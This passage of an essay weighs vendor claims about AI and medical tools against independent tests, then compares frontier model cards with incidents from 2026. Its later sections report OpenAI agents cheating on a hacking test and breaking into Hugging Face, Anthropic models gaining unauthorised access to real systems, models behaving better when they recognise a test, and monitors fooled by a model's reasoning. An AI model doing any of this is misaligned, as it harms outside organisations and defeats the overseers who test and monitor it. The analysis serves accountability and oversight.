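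Seventeen of the 25 manufacturers, including Google, did not take part. Between two and 19 of the 25 systems would have failed, depending on how many of the untested ones missed the 85% mark, so the study is compatible with any failure rate from 8% to 76%. A weak product is one reason to decline such a test, but some manufacturers may have lacked the right European certification, and others may have had no interest in the British market.

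Even fewer companies took part in an earlier American test. For *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) invited 23 companies, and five completed the study, with seven algorithms in total. The algorithms detected between 51% and 86% of the cases the clinics had referred, using images from 23,724 US veterans. When experts regraded a sample, only one algorithm matched the clinics' human graders at both finding disease and clearing healthy eyes. The veterans' clinics refer patients with even mild disease, which explains part of the algorithms' poor results.

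The University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* says that the algorithms "don't perform as well as they claim". The paper compared the algorithms with human graders, not with their makers' figures, so it did not test that claim. Nobody else can test it from the paper's results either, because the researchers agreed not to reveal which company each result belonged to.

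### The three rates side by side

For each field, the table uses the available evidence least affected by selection. The first column counts products or vendors with no public evidence at all, a narrower group than those no outsider has tested. A blank cell means there is no evidence to support a number.

| Field | No public evidence | Tested claims that fell short | Size of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
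| Health | 34% of 173 radiology products (2023) | 4 of 6 Epic tools (by at least 0.03) | Epic's tools had a median retained share of 77% (range 44% to 98%) |
| Driving | | | Autopilot's 43% lower crash rate became 10% lower after adjusting for road type |
| Hiring | 13 of 18 vendors showed nothing on validation (2019) | | |

The driving figure comes from one company's discontinued series of reports. An independent study also found far fewer crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, but two companies are too few to calculate a failure rate. In hiring, the 13 vendors may have had evidence they did not put on their websites. Hiring has no known failure rate because nobody follows up the applicants the software rejects.

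### Biases in the record

Failures attract attention, which makes claims look worse than they are. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) begin *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* by stating that deployed AI systems "often do not work". Their main evidence is 283 cases they chose from a public database of AI incidents and controversies because a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. Like the legal files, these cases show how systems fail but not how often. Raji and colleagues sort them into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, problems that appear only after deployment, and false or misleading communication.

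Vendors who control their own data can make their products look better by withholding or recasting poor results. The best measurements of this effect come from drug trials, because the FDA sees results that companies never publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials with the medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, whereas the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

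Among published studies of drugs and devices, those funded by industry were also about 1.3 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, according to the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017). The usual checks on a study's methods did not explain the difference. A sponsor can run a careful trial and still favor its product by comparing it with a weak alternative or choosing an outcome that is likely to look good. Epic gained a similar advantage by defining sepsis with billing codes, and Tesla by using the average US driver as its comparison, whether or not either company intended it.

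Direct evidence of sponsorship bias in AI is thin. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning for Detecting Referable Age-Related Macular Degeneration* pools 14 studies. Sensitivity was 93% in the six studies with a vendor involved and 89% in the other eight, while specificity was 96% in the vendor studies and 88% in the others. Both gaps favour the vendors, but with so few studies either could be due to chance. Conflicts of interest are common, though. In *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries*, 31 studies with outside data named the tool or its developer. Sixteen declared an interest in the software or the company, and the developer had paid for nine.

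The number of products can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Epic's six tools share a vendor, a style of documentation and a habit of testing at a few sites, so their shortfalls probably have common causes. If the shortfalls of any two tools have a correlation of *r*, then *n* tools carry about as much information about vendors in general as this many unrelated ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

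If the results for Epic's six tools had a correlation of 0.5, a figure I made up for illustration, the six would count as only about 1.7 independent tools. Similarly, three of the five companies in the American eye study also took part in the London one, so the two studies drew largely on the same companies, those willing to be tested.

Finally, products change faster than the evidence about them. The second version of Epic's sepsis model met its claim after the first had failed, so a hospital relying on the old result would now be too pessimistic. Old results can also be too favourable, because a new version may do worse at something the old one did well, and only testing would show this. Some products disappear. In the review of poorer countries, only four of the studies with outside data reported that their tool was on sale, and two of those four were about a company that has since closed.

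Some of these biases raise the rates in the table and others lower them, and nobody has measured their relative sizes for AI. The rates are therefore more useful as a starting point for judging a new claim than as a description of the whole market.

### Adjusting a new claim

A buyer with a new claim and a record of similar ones can combine them:

Expected field result = *w* × claim + (1 − *w*) × class average

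The class average is the average performance of similar products in the field, and *w* is a weight from 0, where the buyer ignores the claim, to 1, where the buyer believes it completely. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it shrinks the distance between the claim and the average. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended much the same correction for experts' forecasts in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), with the weight depending on how well similar past forecasts had matched results.

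Two things determine *w*. If products differ greatly in how good they are, the average says little about any one of them and the claim deserves more weight. If claims are often far from the truth, it deserves less. In the simplest model:

*w* = variance of true performance ÷ (variance of true performance + variance of the errors in claims)

Epic's six tools give a rough value for *w*. Their field scores have a standard deviation of about 0.10, and the gaps between their claimed and field scores have a standard deviation of about 0.07. Squaring these gives the variances, so *w* is 0.0100 ÷ (0.0100 + 0.0049), or about two-thirds.

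Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a new prediction tool with a claimed AUROC of 0.85. The six Epic tools averaged 0.74 in the field, so the expected result is (2/3 × 0.85) + (1/3 × 0.74), or 0.81. This is still too high, because the formula assumes that vendors overstate and understate performance equally, and Epic's claims were too high by an average of 0.08. Subtracting 0.08 from the vendor's claim gives 0.77, which lowers the expected result to 0.76. The hospital should therefore expect the tool to retain about three-quarters of its claimed advantage over chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

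The hospital should not rely on the second decimal place, because six tools from one vendor are so few that a straight line fitted to their claimed and field scores is consistent with any *w* from 0 to 1. It should also adjust *w* to the evidence behind the claim. A *w* well above two-thirds is justified if outsiders tested the tool at many hospitals, using the outcome the buyer cares about, and a lower one if the vendor tested it only once, on old records from one site.

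The choice of class can matter as much as the weight. If the new tool is a sepsis model that the hospital will retrain on its own patients, a closer comparison is the second version of Epic's model, which averaged about 0.88 at the five health systems that retrained it. With that class and the same weight, the expected result is 0.86, slightly better than the claim. But that class contains only one model, and its tests included many emergency patients who were easy to rank.

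Both forecasts are for an average hospital, and any one hospital could differ greatly from it. Patel and colleagues recommend running a tool silently on local patients before anyone acts on its scores. If enough of those patients develop the condition, the hospital can rely mostly on its own result rather than on the developer's claim or the record of similar tools.

### What a passed test adds

Many claims, such as a company's claim that its product is safe or unbiased, are either true or false and have no score to shrink. When the evidence is that the product passed a test, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the claim is true. The numbers in this example are invented.

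In a hypothetical set of 2,000 claims, half are true. 95% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones pass the developer's own test, because the developer chose a test that its product was likely to pass. A claim that passes has a 61% chance of being true (950 of 1,550), up from 50%. If 90% of the remaining true claims and 20% of the remaining false ones then pass an independent test, a claim that passes both has an 88% chance of being true (855 of 975).

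| Evidence | True claims left | False claims left | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Passed the developer's test | 950 | 600 | 61% |
| Passed both tests | 855 | 120 | 88% |
| Passed both, with a flaw in common | 855 | 360 | 70% |
| Passed the developer's test, failed the independent one | 95 | 480 | 17% |

Passing the independent test is stronger evidence because most false claims fail it. If nearly every claim passes a test, passing is weak evidence, no matter how many true claims pass.

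The 88% also depends on the two tests making their mistakes separately. In the fourth row, 600 false claims pass the developer's test, half of them because of a flaw that the independent test shares. Those 300 pass the independent test too. It catches 80% of the other 300, which leaves 360 false claims and a 70% chance. If the shared flaw accounted for all 600, the chance would be 59%, slightly lower than before the second test, because that test would reject some true claims and no false ones. Something close to this happened with Epic's first sepsis model. An outside team defined sepsis by billing codes, as Epic had, and got a score at the top of Epic's range.

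Selective publication weakens the evidence in a similar way. Suppose a developer runs three versions of its test and publishes only one that its product passed. If the versions' errors are independent, 94% of false claims and nearly all true ones will pass at least one version. A published pass then raises the chance that the claim is true from 50% to only 52%.

The result also depends on the starting figure. If only one claim in five were true to begin with, passing both tests would raise the chance that a claim is true to 64% instead of 88%. A reader with no estimate of this base rate cannot turn a passed test into a probability.

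### Whether the record carries over to frontier developers

A frontier developer's claim that its model is safe enough belongs to many classes, including claims about AI products, companies' judgements of their own products' safety, and claims by that developer. Each class could have a different failure rate, which philosophers call the reference class problem. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The developer's earlier safety claims would be the natural choice, but few have a known outcome. Claims about AI products in general have better statistics but resemble the new claim less.

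One argument for using the wider class is that the same kinds of failure recur. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprints Raji and colleagues' list of failures and suggests that products built on general-purpose AI may be no different from other products in this respect. It adds that representative tests are hard to design for these systems and that some problems may appear only in real use.

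In 2022 Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature", arguing that AI has to work before it can work too well. General-purpose models have since become far more capable, so the existence of products that don't work no longer justifies dismissing that fear.

But a product that works can still come with a misleading claim. Raji and colleagues report that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran Amazon's face-recognition software on photographs of members of the US Congress and got 28 false matches with police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should accept only matches with a confidence of at least 95%. The ACLU had used the software's default setting, and Amazon's marketing had used 80% or 85%. A safety result for a frontier model could mislead in the same way if the developer tests the model with one set of safeguards and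 customers use it with another.

Careless testing also tends to favour safety claims, when it would usually count against a claim that a product works. A company that says its software finds cancer needs the software to succeed in the test, but a company that says its model cannot help someone build a weapon needs the model to fail. The model can fail because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time.

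One reason to trust frontier developers more than the record suggests is that experts read their reports, and many of them can try a released model the same day, whereas Epic kept its documentation behind a customer login. This helps readers check claims about how a released model behaves, but it helps much less with claims about unreleased models or the developer's private tests, which readers have to accept as reported.

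Developers also publish some results that make their models look bad. A company has little reason to invent such results, and reporting them suggests that its models can fail its tests. In the example above, that would put the pass rate for false claims below 60%. How far below depends on what the developer left out. The antidepressant companies also published a few of their negative trials, and doctors learned what was missing only because a regulator held the full set. Readers of a model card usually have no comparable record to check.

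Concern for reputation is a weaker reason to trust a developer's safety claims. A frontier developer has a lot to lose if customers or governments catch it making a false one, but so did IBM, Tesla and General Motors, which owned Cruise. Fear of damage to its reputation discourages a company from making false claims only if someone is likely to expose them, and it can also tempt the company to hide bad news.

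Other differences justify less trust. The worst harms that developers worry about are rare or have never happened, so experience hardly tests safety claims about them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model's yearly chance of causing a disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. A year without a disaster raises the probability that the lower figure is correct from 50% to only 50.2%. Hospitals, by contrast, could learn within months that a sepsis tool was missing most of their sepsis cases.

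Even for more common harms, nobody collects outcomes the way a hospital does. If someone uses a chatbot's advice to commit fraud, the developer may never hear of it, and the victim and the police may not know a chatbot was involved. Frontier developers also replace their models quickly, so outsiders may finish a careful test of one model after most customers have moved to the next.

A model may also behave differently in a test because the test contains clues that it is a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this until 2015, although the company designed them to. Their software recognised the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution only then. A language model receives the whole test as text, and an artificial scenario can contain many clues. If the model behaves better when those clues are present, the results will overstate its safety in ordinary use. An independent evaluator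 using similar scenarios would get the same misleading result, so a second pass would add much less than the rise from 61% to 88% in the example.

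## Model cards compared with outside tests and later events

Frontier developers have published enough model cards for outsiders to compare some of the cards' statements with later tests and events. Outsiders with access to a newly released model can try to reproduce its mathematics score, but almost none can check whether the developer's test computers could reach the internet. In 2026, some test computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet turned out to have access to it.

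### What a 2026 card contains

The May 2025 model card for Claude Opus 4 already had most of the parts of a current card. Anthropic reported pre-release safety tests, the model's behaviour when users broke the usage policy, and checks for "reward hacking", which means getting a high mark in a way the test's designers did not intend. It also reported on safety in coding and computer use and, for the first time, assessed the model's alignment in detail.

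The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, describes at length how the model behaves when it works on its own. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial set of notes on the card, lists the main results. In one test the finished model failed 0.8% of the time, against 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. In another, where the testers wrote the start of the model's response, it behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, against 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. The new model did better in both tests, but someone who read only the first result would think destructive behaviour had almost disappeared.

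The statements in such a card fall into four kinds, and outsiders can repeat some much more easily than others.

| Kind of statement | Example | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | The share of a set of mathematics problems that a model solves | Usually, if the model is on sale and the test is available |
| Safeguard result | How often a model or its filters prevent harmful answers and actions | Partly, by testing the released product, though developers keep many of their own test cases private |
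| Claim about the test environment | The model had no internet access during a test | Only with the developer's records |
| Overall risk judgement | Anthropic's "very low alignment risk" for Claude Fable 5 | No, but an outsider can review the reasoning |

Whether outsiders can check a developer's claim depends as much on their access to the model as on the kind of claim. Because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to its partners, most outsiders could not reproduce even its capability scores.

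Some figures also depend on records that only the developer holds. Using automated monitoring, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview got round a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. In ten million responses, that could still mean up to 1,000 cases of getting round a restriction and 20 of clear dishonesty. The figures also leave out any cases the monitoring missed.

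### Capability scores

In the best-known mismatch, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions on which earlier models had scored below 2%. The research group Epoch AI, which had built the test with OpenAI's funding, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Because guessing earns almost nothing on FrontierMath, the released model kept at most about 40% of its announced score, slightly less than the weakest of Epic's six tools kept of its own.

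Epoch suggested several innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI might have used more computing time per question or better supporting software, and the two had used different sets of FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's original chart also included a lower score, obtained with less computing, that was close to Epoch's result. The 25% was probably accurate for a version and an amount of computing that customers could not buy, so, as with Epic's first sepsis model, buyers could not use the figure to learn what they needed to know.

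By March 2026, OpenAI's and Epoch's figures agreed. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the main FrontierMath problems and 38% on the hardest ones, and Epoch, which had access to the model before its release, reported the same scores. They may match exactly because OpenAI was quoting Epoch's result, which would mean there was only one measurement. Even then, a single measurement by an outsider is better for a buyer than one by the developer.

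A repeated score can be correct and still be a poor guide to how useful a model is at work. Chowdhury and Kumar argue in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* that models with impressive benchmark results often perform unreliably in practice. One of their examples is Devin, a coding agent that did well on a standard software test but got stuck in slow, error-prone loops when users gave it complicated problems. Chowdhury and Kumar have an interest in this conclusion because they run a business that sells evaluations, and newer products have since overtaken the ones they discuss. The Oxford chatbot study is better evidence for the same point.

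A test can also have a flaw that affects every run. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that when OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym in July 2026, its agents developed a general way to cheat within four hours. A reader's comment on the report notes the investigators' estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs in the test could not be broken into in the intended way. If so, an honest agent could score no more than about 60% to 70%, and a higher score would be evidence of cheating.

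### Safeguard results

Government testers can try harder than most outsiders to defeat a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also found that this was getting harder. The expert time needed to find a widely applicable method rose from minutes to several hours between two models released six months apart.

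These findings contradict any claim that a model's safeguards cannot be beaten, but developers seldom make that claim. A typical card gives the share of harmful requests that a model refuses or a filter blocks, and that share can be high even if a determined expert eventually gets through. The institute did not name the models it compared, so readers cannot check a particular card against its results. The trend supports developers' claims that their safeguards have improved.

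A filter can also pass every test but not be running when people use the model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where outside contractors rate and talk to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, and that about 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Testing the filters themselves would not have revealed this, because the fault was in where Anthropic applied them.

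Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the affected conversations, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises that deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring about harm, although staff would not have seen anything the search missed. It is less reassuring about how well Anthropic knows its own systems, and the company itself concluded that other similar problems unknown to it were now more likely.

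### What testers assumed about the test environment

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed four incidents from 2026 in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests, and the UK AI Security Institute reported a related problem in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. In each case, the testers had relied on an assumption that readers of the results would probably have shared.

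| Test | What the testers assumed | What later emerged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off test systems) would work separately | About 1,200 agents had used a shared message board |
| Anthropic | The models had no internet access | A configuration error had left them online |
| Anthropic | Its checks before release would reveal misalignment this severe | They gave no warning of it |
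| UK AI Security Institute | With internet access on, the model would keep to the exercise | It went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs |

OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). People outside the company first believed one or two agents were responsible. Outside investigators put the number at about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

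Those investigators came from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and they took no payment. But the agreement limited them to agents' behaviour connected with the attack, and they could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went or how good the company's own investigation was. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, so the review left out the beginning and end of the episode. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

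Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of their report. OpenAI could remove material before publication, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They could not question the unreleased model that was behind most of the activity, and OpenAI had also closed that model to its own researchers. Because they had many transcripts to read and little time, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. In at least one case, an analysis by a GPT-5.6 model did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive.

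The investigators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, and the company let them return twice when the first data proved inadequate, so readers who concluded that nobody should call such a review independent were too harsh. The complaint about scope is stronger, because the investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's own technical report. A reader who wants to know whether OpenAI's test systems are now safe has to rely on the company.

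Anthropic's incidents took longer to come to light. The company began looking two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, searched about 141,000 transcripts, and reported three incidents on 30 July. Members of Congress complained in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar that the earliest, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic's search improved when it prepared for an outside investigation by METR. While assembling records in August, before the investigation began, it found transcripts that the first search had missed, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

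Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven test runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts searched. Most of those transcripts had little chance of containing such an incident, so this rate doesn't predict how often one would occur in similar security tests. A developer could report a reassuringly small percentage like this one and leave out the most important cases.

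Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. By September, after altering the evidence in the transcripts and rerunning the models, it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue the task. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on the model's own statements. It also judged the behaviour more severe than anything it had reported in its system cards, though not a new kind of misalignment.

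This is the closest available comparison between model cards and later events, and the results are mixed. The cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour, so a careful reader had some warning of the type of problem but not of its severity. Anthropic says it had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation.

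The incidents also do not show that Anthropic's commercial products would have done the same. The models ran without the security filters that normally accompany a release. According to Anthropic's own tests, the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. Anthropic's August review, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reports several faulty test set-ups but no case of a model breaking out of its standard sandbox to reach outside systems it should not have.

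Anthropic tried a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the target was simulated. Model card figures based on monitors of this kind will undercount bad behaviour whenever the model has first wrongly concluded that the behaviour is harmless.

The British case had a different cause. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice then, and had switched off the model's security filters. The test therefore does not measure the filters' strength, but it shows that an independent tester can also misjudge a test environment.

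In October 2026 Anthropic reported more unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use, mostly cases of working around restrictions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier incidents. The company has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Working around a restriction is one of the behaviours that Anthropic had counted in the Mythos Preview card and found to be very rare. A model that does enough work will still show a rare behaviour regularly, so the October cases do not contradict the low rate.

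### Overall risk judgements

Anthropic has revised its overall judgements as well as its account of the incidents. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), a companion to its model cards, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as very low. In August it raised the rating to low because the incidents had made it less certain, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It also raised its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from very low to low, because the earlier report had not considered the contractor platforms.

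The February report was wrong about which systems Anthropic needed to examine, and outside readers had no way to notice. They also cannot tell how large the changes were, since "low" could mean twice the risk of "very low" or a hundred times as much. Neither change means that a disaster happened or that the first judgement was dishonest.

Outsiders can still check whether the published reasons support a developer's conclusion. METR did this, with access to some unpublished material, for the part of Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI systems could automate dangerous research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is a weaker finding than a failed replication, because a poorly supported judgement can still be correct.

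### Thin, late and missing cards

Even an accurate card is little help if it leaves out what the reader needs. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, though some of the fall probably reflects tougher questions and the addition of less open companies. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The index doesn't measure safety, and it gives credit for disclosures on subjects such as training data, which bear only indirectly on whether a model is dangerous.

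Some developers published model cards late or not at all. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the model's first card, and xAI published one for Grok 4 more than a month after launch. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 because it said the model was not a frontier model. Customers were using all three models while no card was available.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on the website Hugging Face and found that 498 had a model card. About three-quarters of the cards had safety-related fields, but many of these contained only general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, and described no test that someone else could repeat. Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones. Part of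 the study relied on counting safety keywords, which shows whether a developer mentioned a subject but not whether it reported anything useful.

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) found much the same in a smaller comparison of ten cards against AI ethics guidelines. All ten described the quality of the model's training data or test results, six assessed the risks of using the model, and only one gave details of an audit. Most of the cards came from smaller developers, and the long cards from frontier companies would do better on risk.

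Those long cards also leave a gap, because developers normally write them for models they are about to release. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and one of Anthropic's four incidents also involved an internal research model. Anthropic's August report mentions another unreleased model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that has not completed its full set of pre-release tests. People who learn about models from their cards would know little about the ones that caused some of the worst incidents of 2026.

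David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and worked on them for 12 launches, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic in October 2026 that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough". He believes OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

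Robinson's account deserves weight because he knew the process better than any outsider. His criticism, as these outlets describe it, is about OpenAI's culture and pace. That is a reason to doubt how thorough the work behind the reports was, but he doesn't point to a false figure in any of them.

California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. No court has ruled on the allegation. As in the cases against Tesla, the most useful evidence for outsiders may be internal documents disclosed during the lawsuit, particularly any that record what staff thought of the test system before July.

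### When developers publish bad news

Developers have themselves published much of the evidence against them. Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could analyse it. In February it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more susceptible to harmful misuse in some computer-use tests, and that this included knowingly giving small amounts of support to work on chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). A company that used its model cards and reports only as advertising would have left these results out.

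Anthropic also asked one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, to review a section of its August report, and published the resulting criticism. The model, which had access to internal messages and documents, wrote that the section was candid and largely faithful but that one part was more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that the company had removed all details of one of the incidents most informative about alignment. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair but did not change the report. Readers learned from the review that something had been left out, but a Claude model's review of Claude models is poor evidence that nothing else is missing.

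In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he had been sceptical of these reports but came to think better of them because Anthropic was revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. His approval depends on the company not silently leaving out the worst. Some of Anthropic's admissions followed outside pressure. It learned from an outside tip that contractors had gained access to models they should not have had, and the UK AI Security Institute published its findings on Mythos 5 eleven weeks before Anthropic's full assessment.

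A company's report of its own failures is useful even when it is incomplete, because it gives outsiders specific questions to ask other companies. The Next Web found that no rival had released a comparable account of failures in its own safeguards, so ranking companies by the number of failures they admit would put the most open one last.

### Who can now check a developer's claims

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model or about how the developer manages that risk. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and must not misrepresent whether they follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and states how involved outside evaluators were. This requirement should make late model cards rarer.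 The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The law is narrower than this may suggest. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, so an inflated mathematics score would not count. It also excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's February judgement that its risk was very low would probably qualify, since the company seems not to have known about the gap in its filters. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and the public cannot see the incident reports they must send to the state.

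The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives outsiders more access to the models themselves. Signing it is voluntary, but it sets out a way to comply with the binding AI Act, whose threshold for training compute is a tenth of SB 53's. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most powerful models. They must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The AI Act also lets the European Commission demand documents and test models itself. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose fines.

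Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have also agreed to hire independent auditors in the United States by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies are supposed to hire auditors before the requirements for passing an audit are settled.

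| Who checks | What they may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Published reports, and internal documents through a lawsuit | Only catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable good-faith mistakes |
| EU AI Office | The developer's full report on a model, and more on request | The public may get only a summary |
| Evaluators under the EU code | The model's most capable version, its written reasoning, and a version with few safeguards | The developer chooses them, and exceptions apply |
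| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, and staff | Mostly one week of activity, and no access to the main model |
| METR at Anthropic | Transcripts from before and after the incidents, and staff who may share confidential information | Eight weeks at first, with an extension only if both sides agree |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Probably internal controls, on terms still to be set | Voluntary, and standards come after the hiring deadline |

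The new auditors could be most useful for checking the claims that outsiders find hardest to test. An auditor of internal controls might ask for proof that a test system is offline, or that a filter runs on every route people use to reach a model. Either request could have exposed a problem that Anthropic missed for months, and the auditor would not need to understand how the model works.

What the public learns from an outside audit will depend on the contracts. Pymetrics let its auditors publish unfavourable findings, while HireVue used a legal agreement to restrict access to its audit. METR's agreement with OpenAI allowed publication but ruled out a verdict on the safeguards, the part a customer would most want an auditor to examine.

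## Safety cases and what outside review finds in them

An auditor who can inspect a developer's internal controls also needs to know what the controls should achieve and why the developer thinks they are enough. A safety case should explain both. It has to connect each piece of evidence to a conclusion, so a reviewer can point to the step that fails, which is hard to do with a model card.

### The parts of a safety case

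Suppose a hospital wants a tool that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis. The table gives a small safety case for the tool, with invented figures.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The tool is safe enough to use on this hospital's adult wards for one year, alongside the usual checks |
| Sub-claim 1 | The tool flags at least 80% of sepsis cases before treatment starts |
| Sub-claim 2 | Nurses answer at least 90% of alarms within 30 minutes |
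| Sub-claim 3 | Staff notice within an hour if the tool stops working |
| Evidence for 1 | In the vendor's test at three other hospitals, the tool flagged 850 of 1,000 cases |
| Evidence for 2 | In a trial at the same three hospitals, nurses answered 94% of alarms in time |
| Evidence for 3 | Staff at this hospital passed a drill |
| Assumption | Patients at the three hospitals resemble the patients here |
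| Defeater | This hospital treats far more people with cancer |

Buhl and colleagues use "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so the safety case's author has to say which risks are unacceptable. The author must also argue that the sub-claims together are enough to establish the top claim. In this example, no sub-claim covers the possibility that nurses will check patients less carefully because they trust the tool, so a reviewer could accept all the evidence and still reject the top claim.

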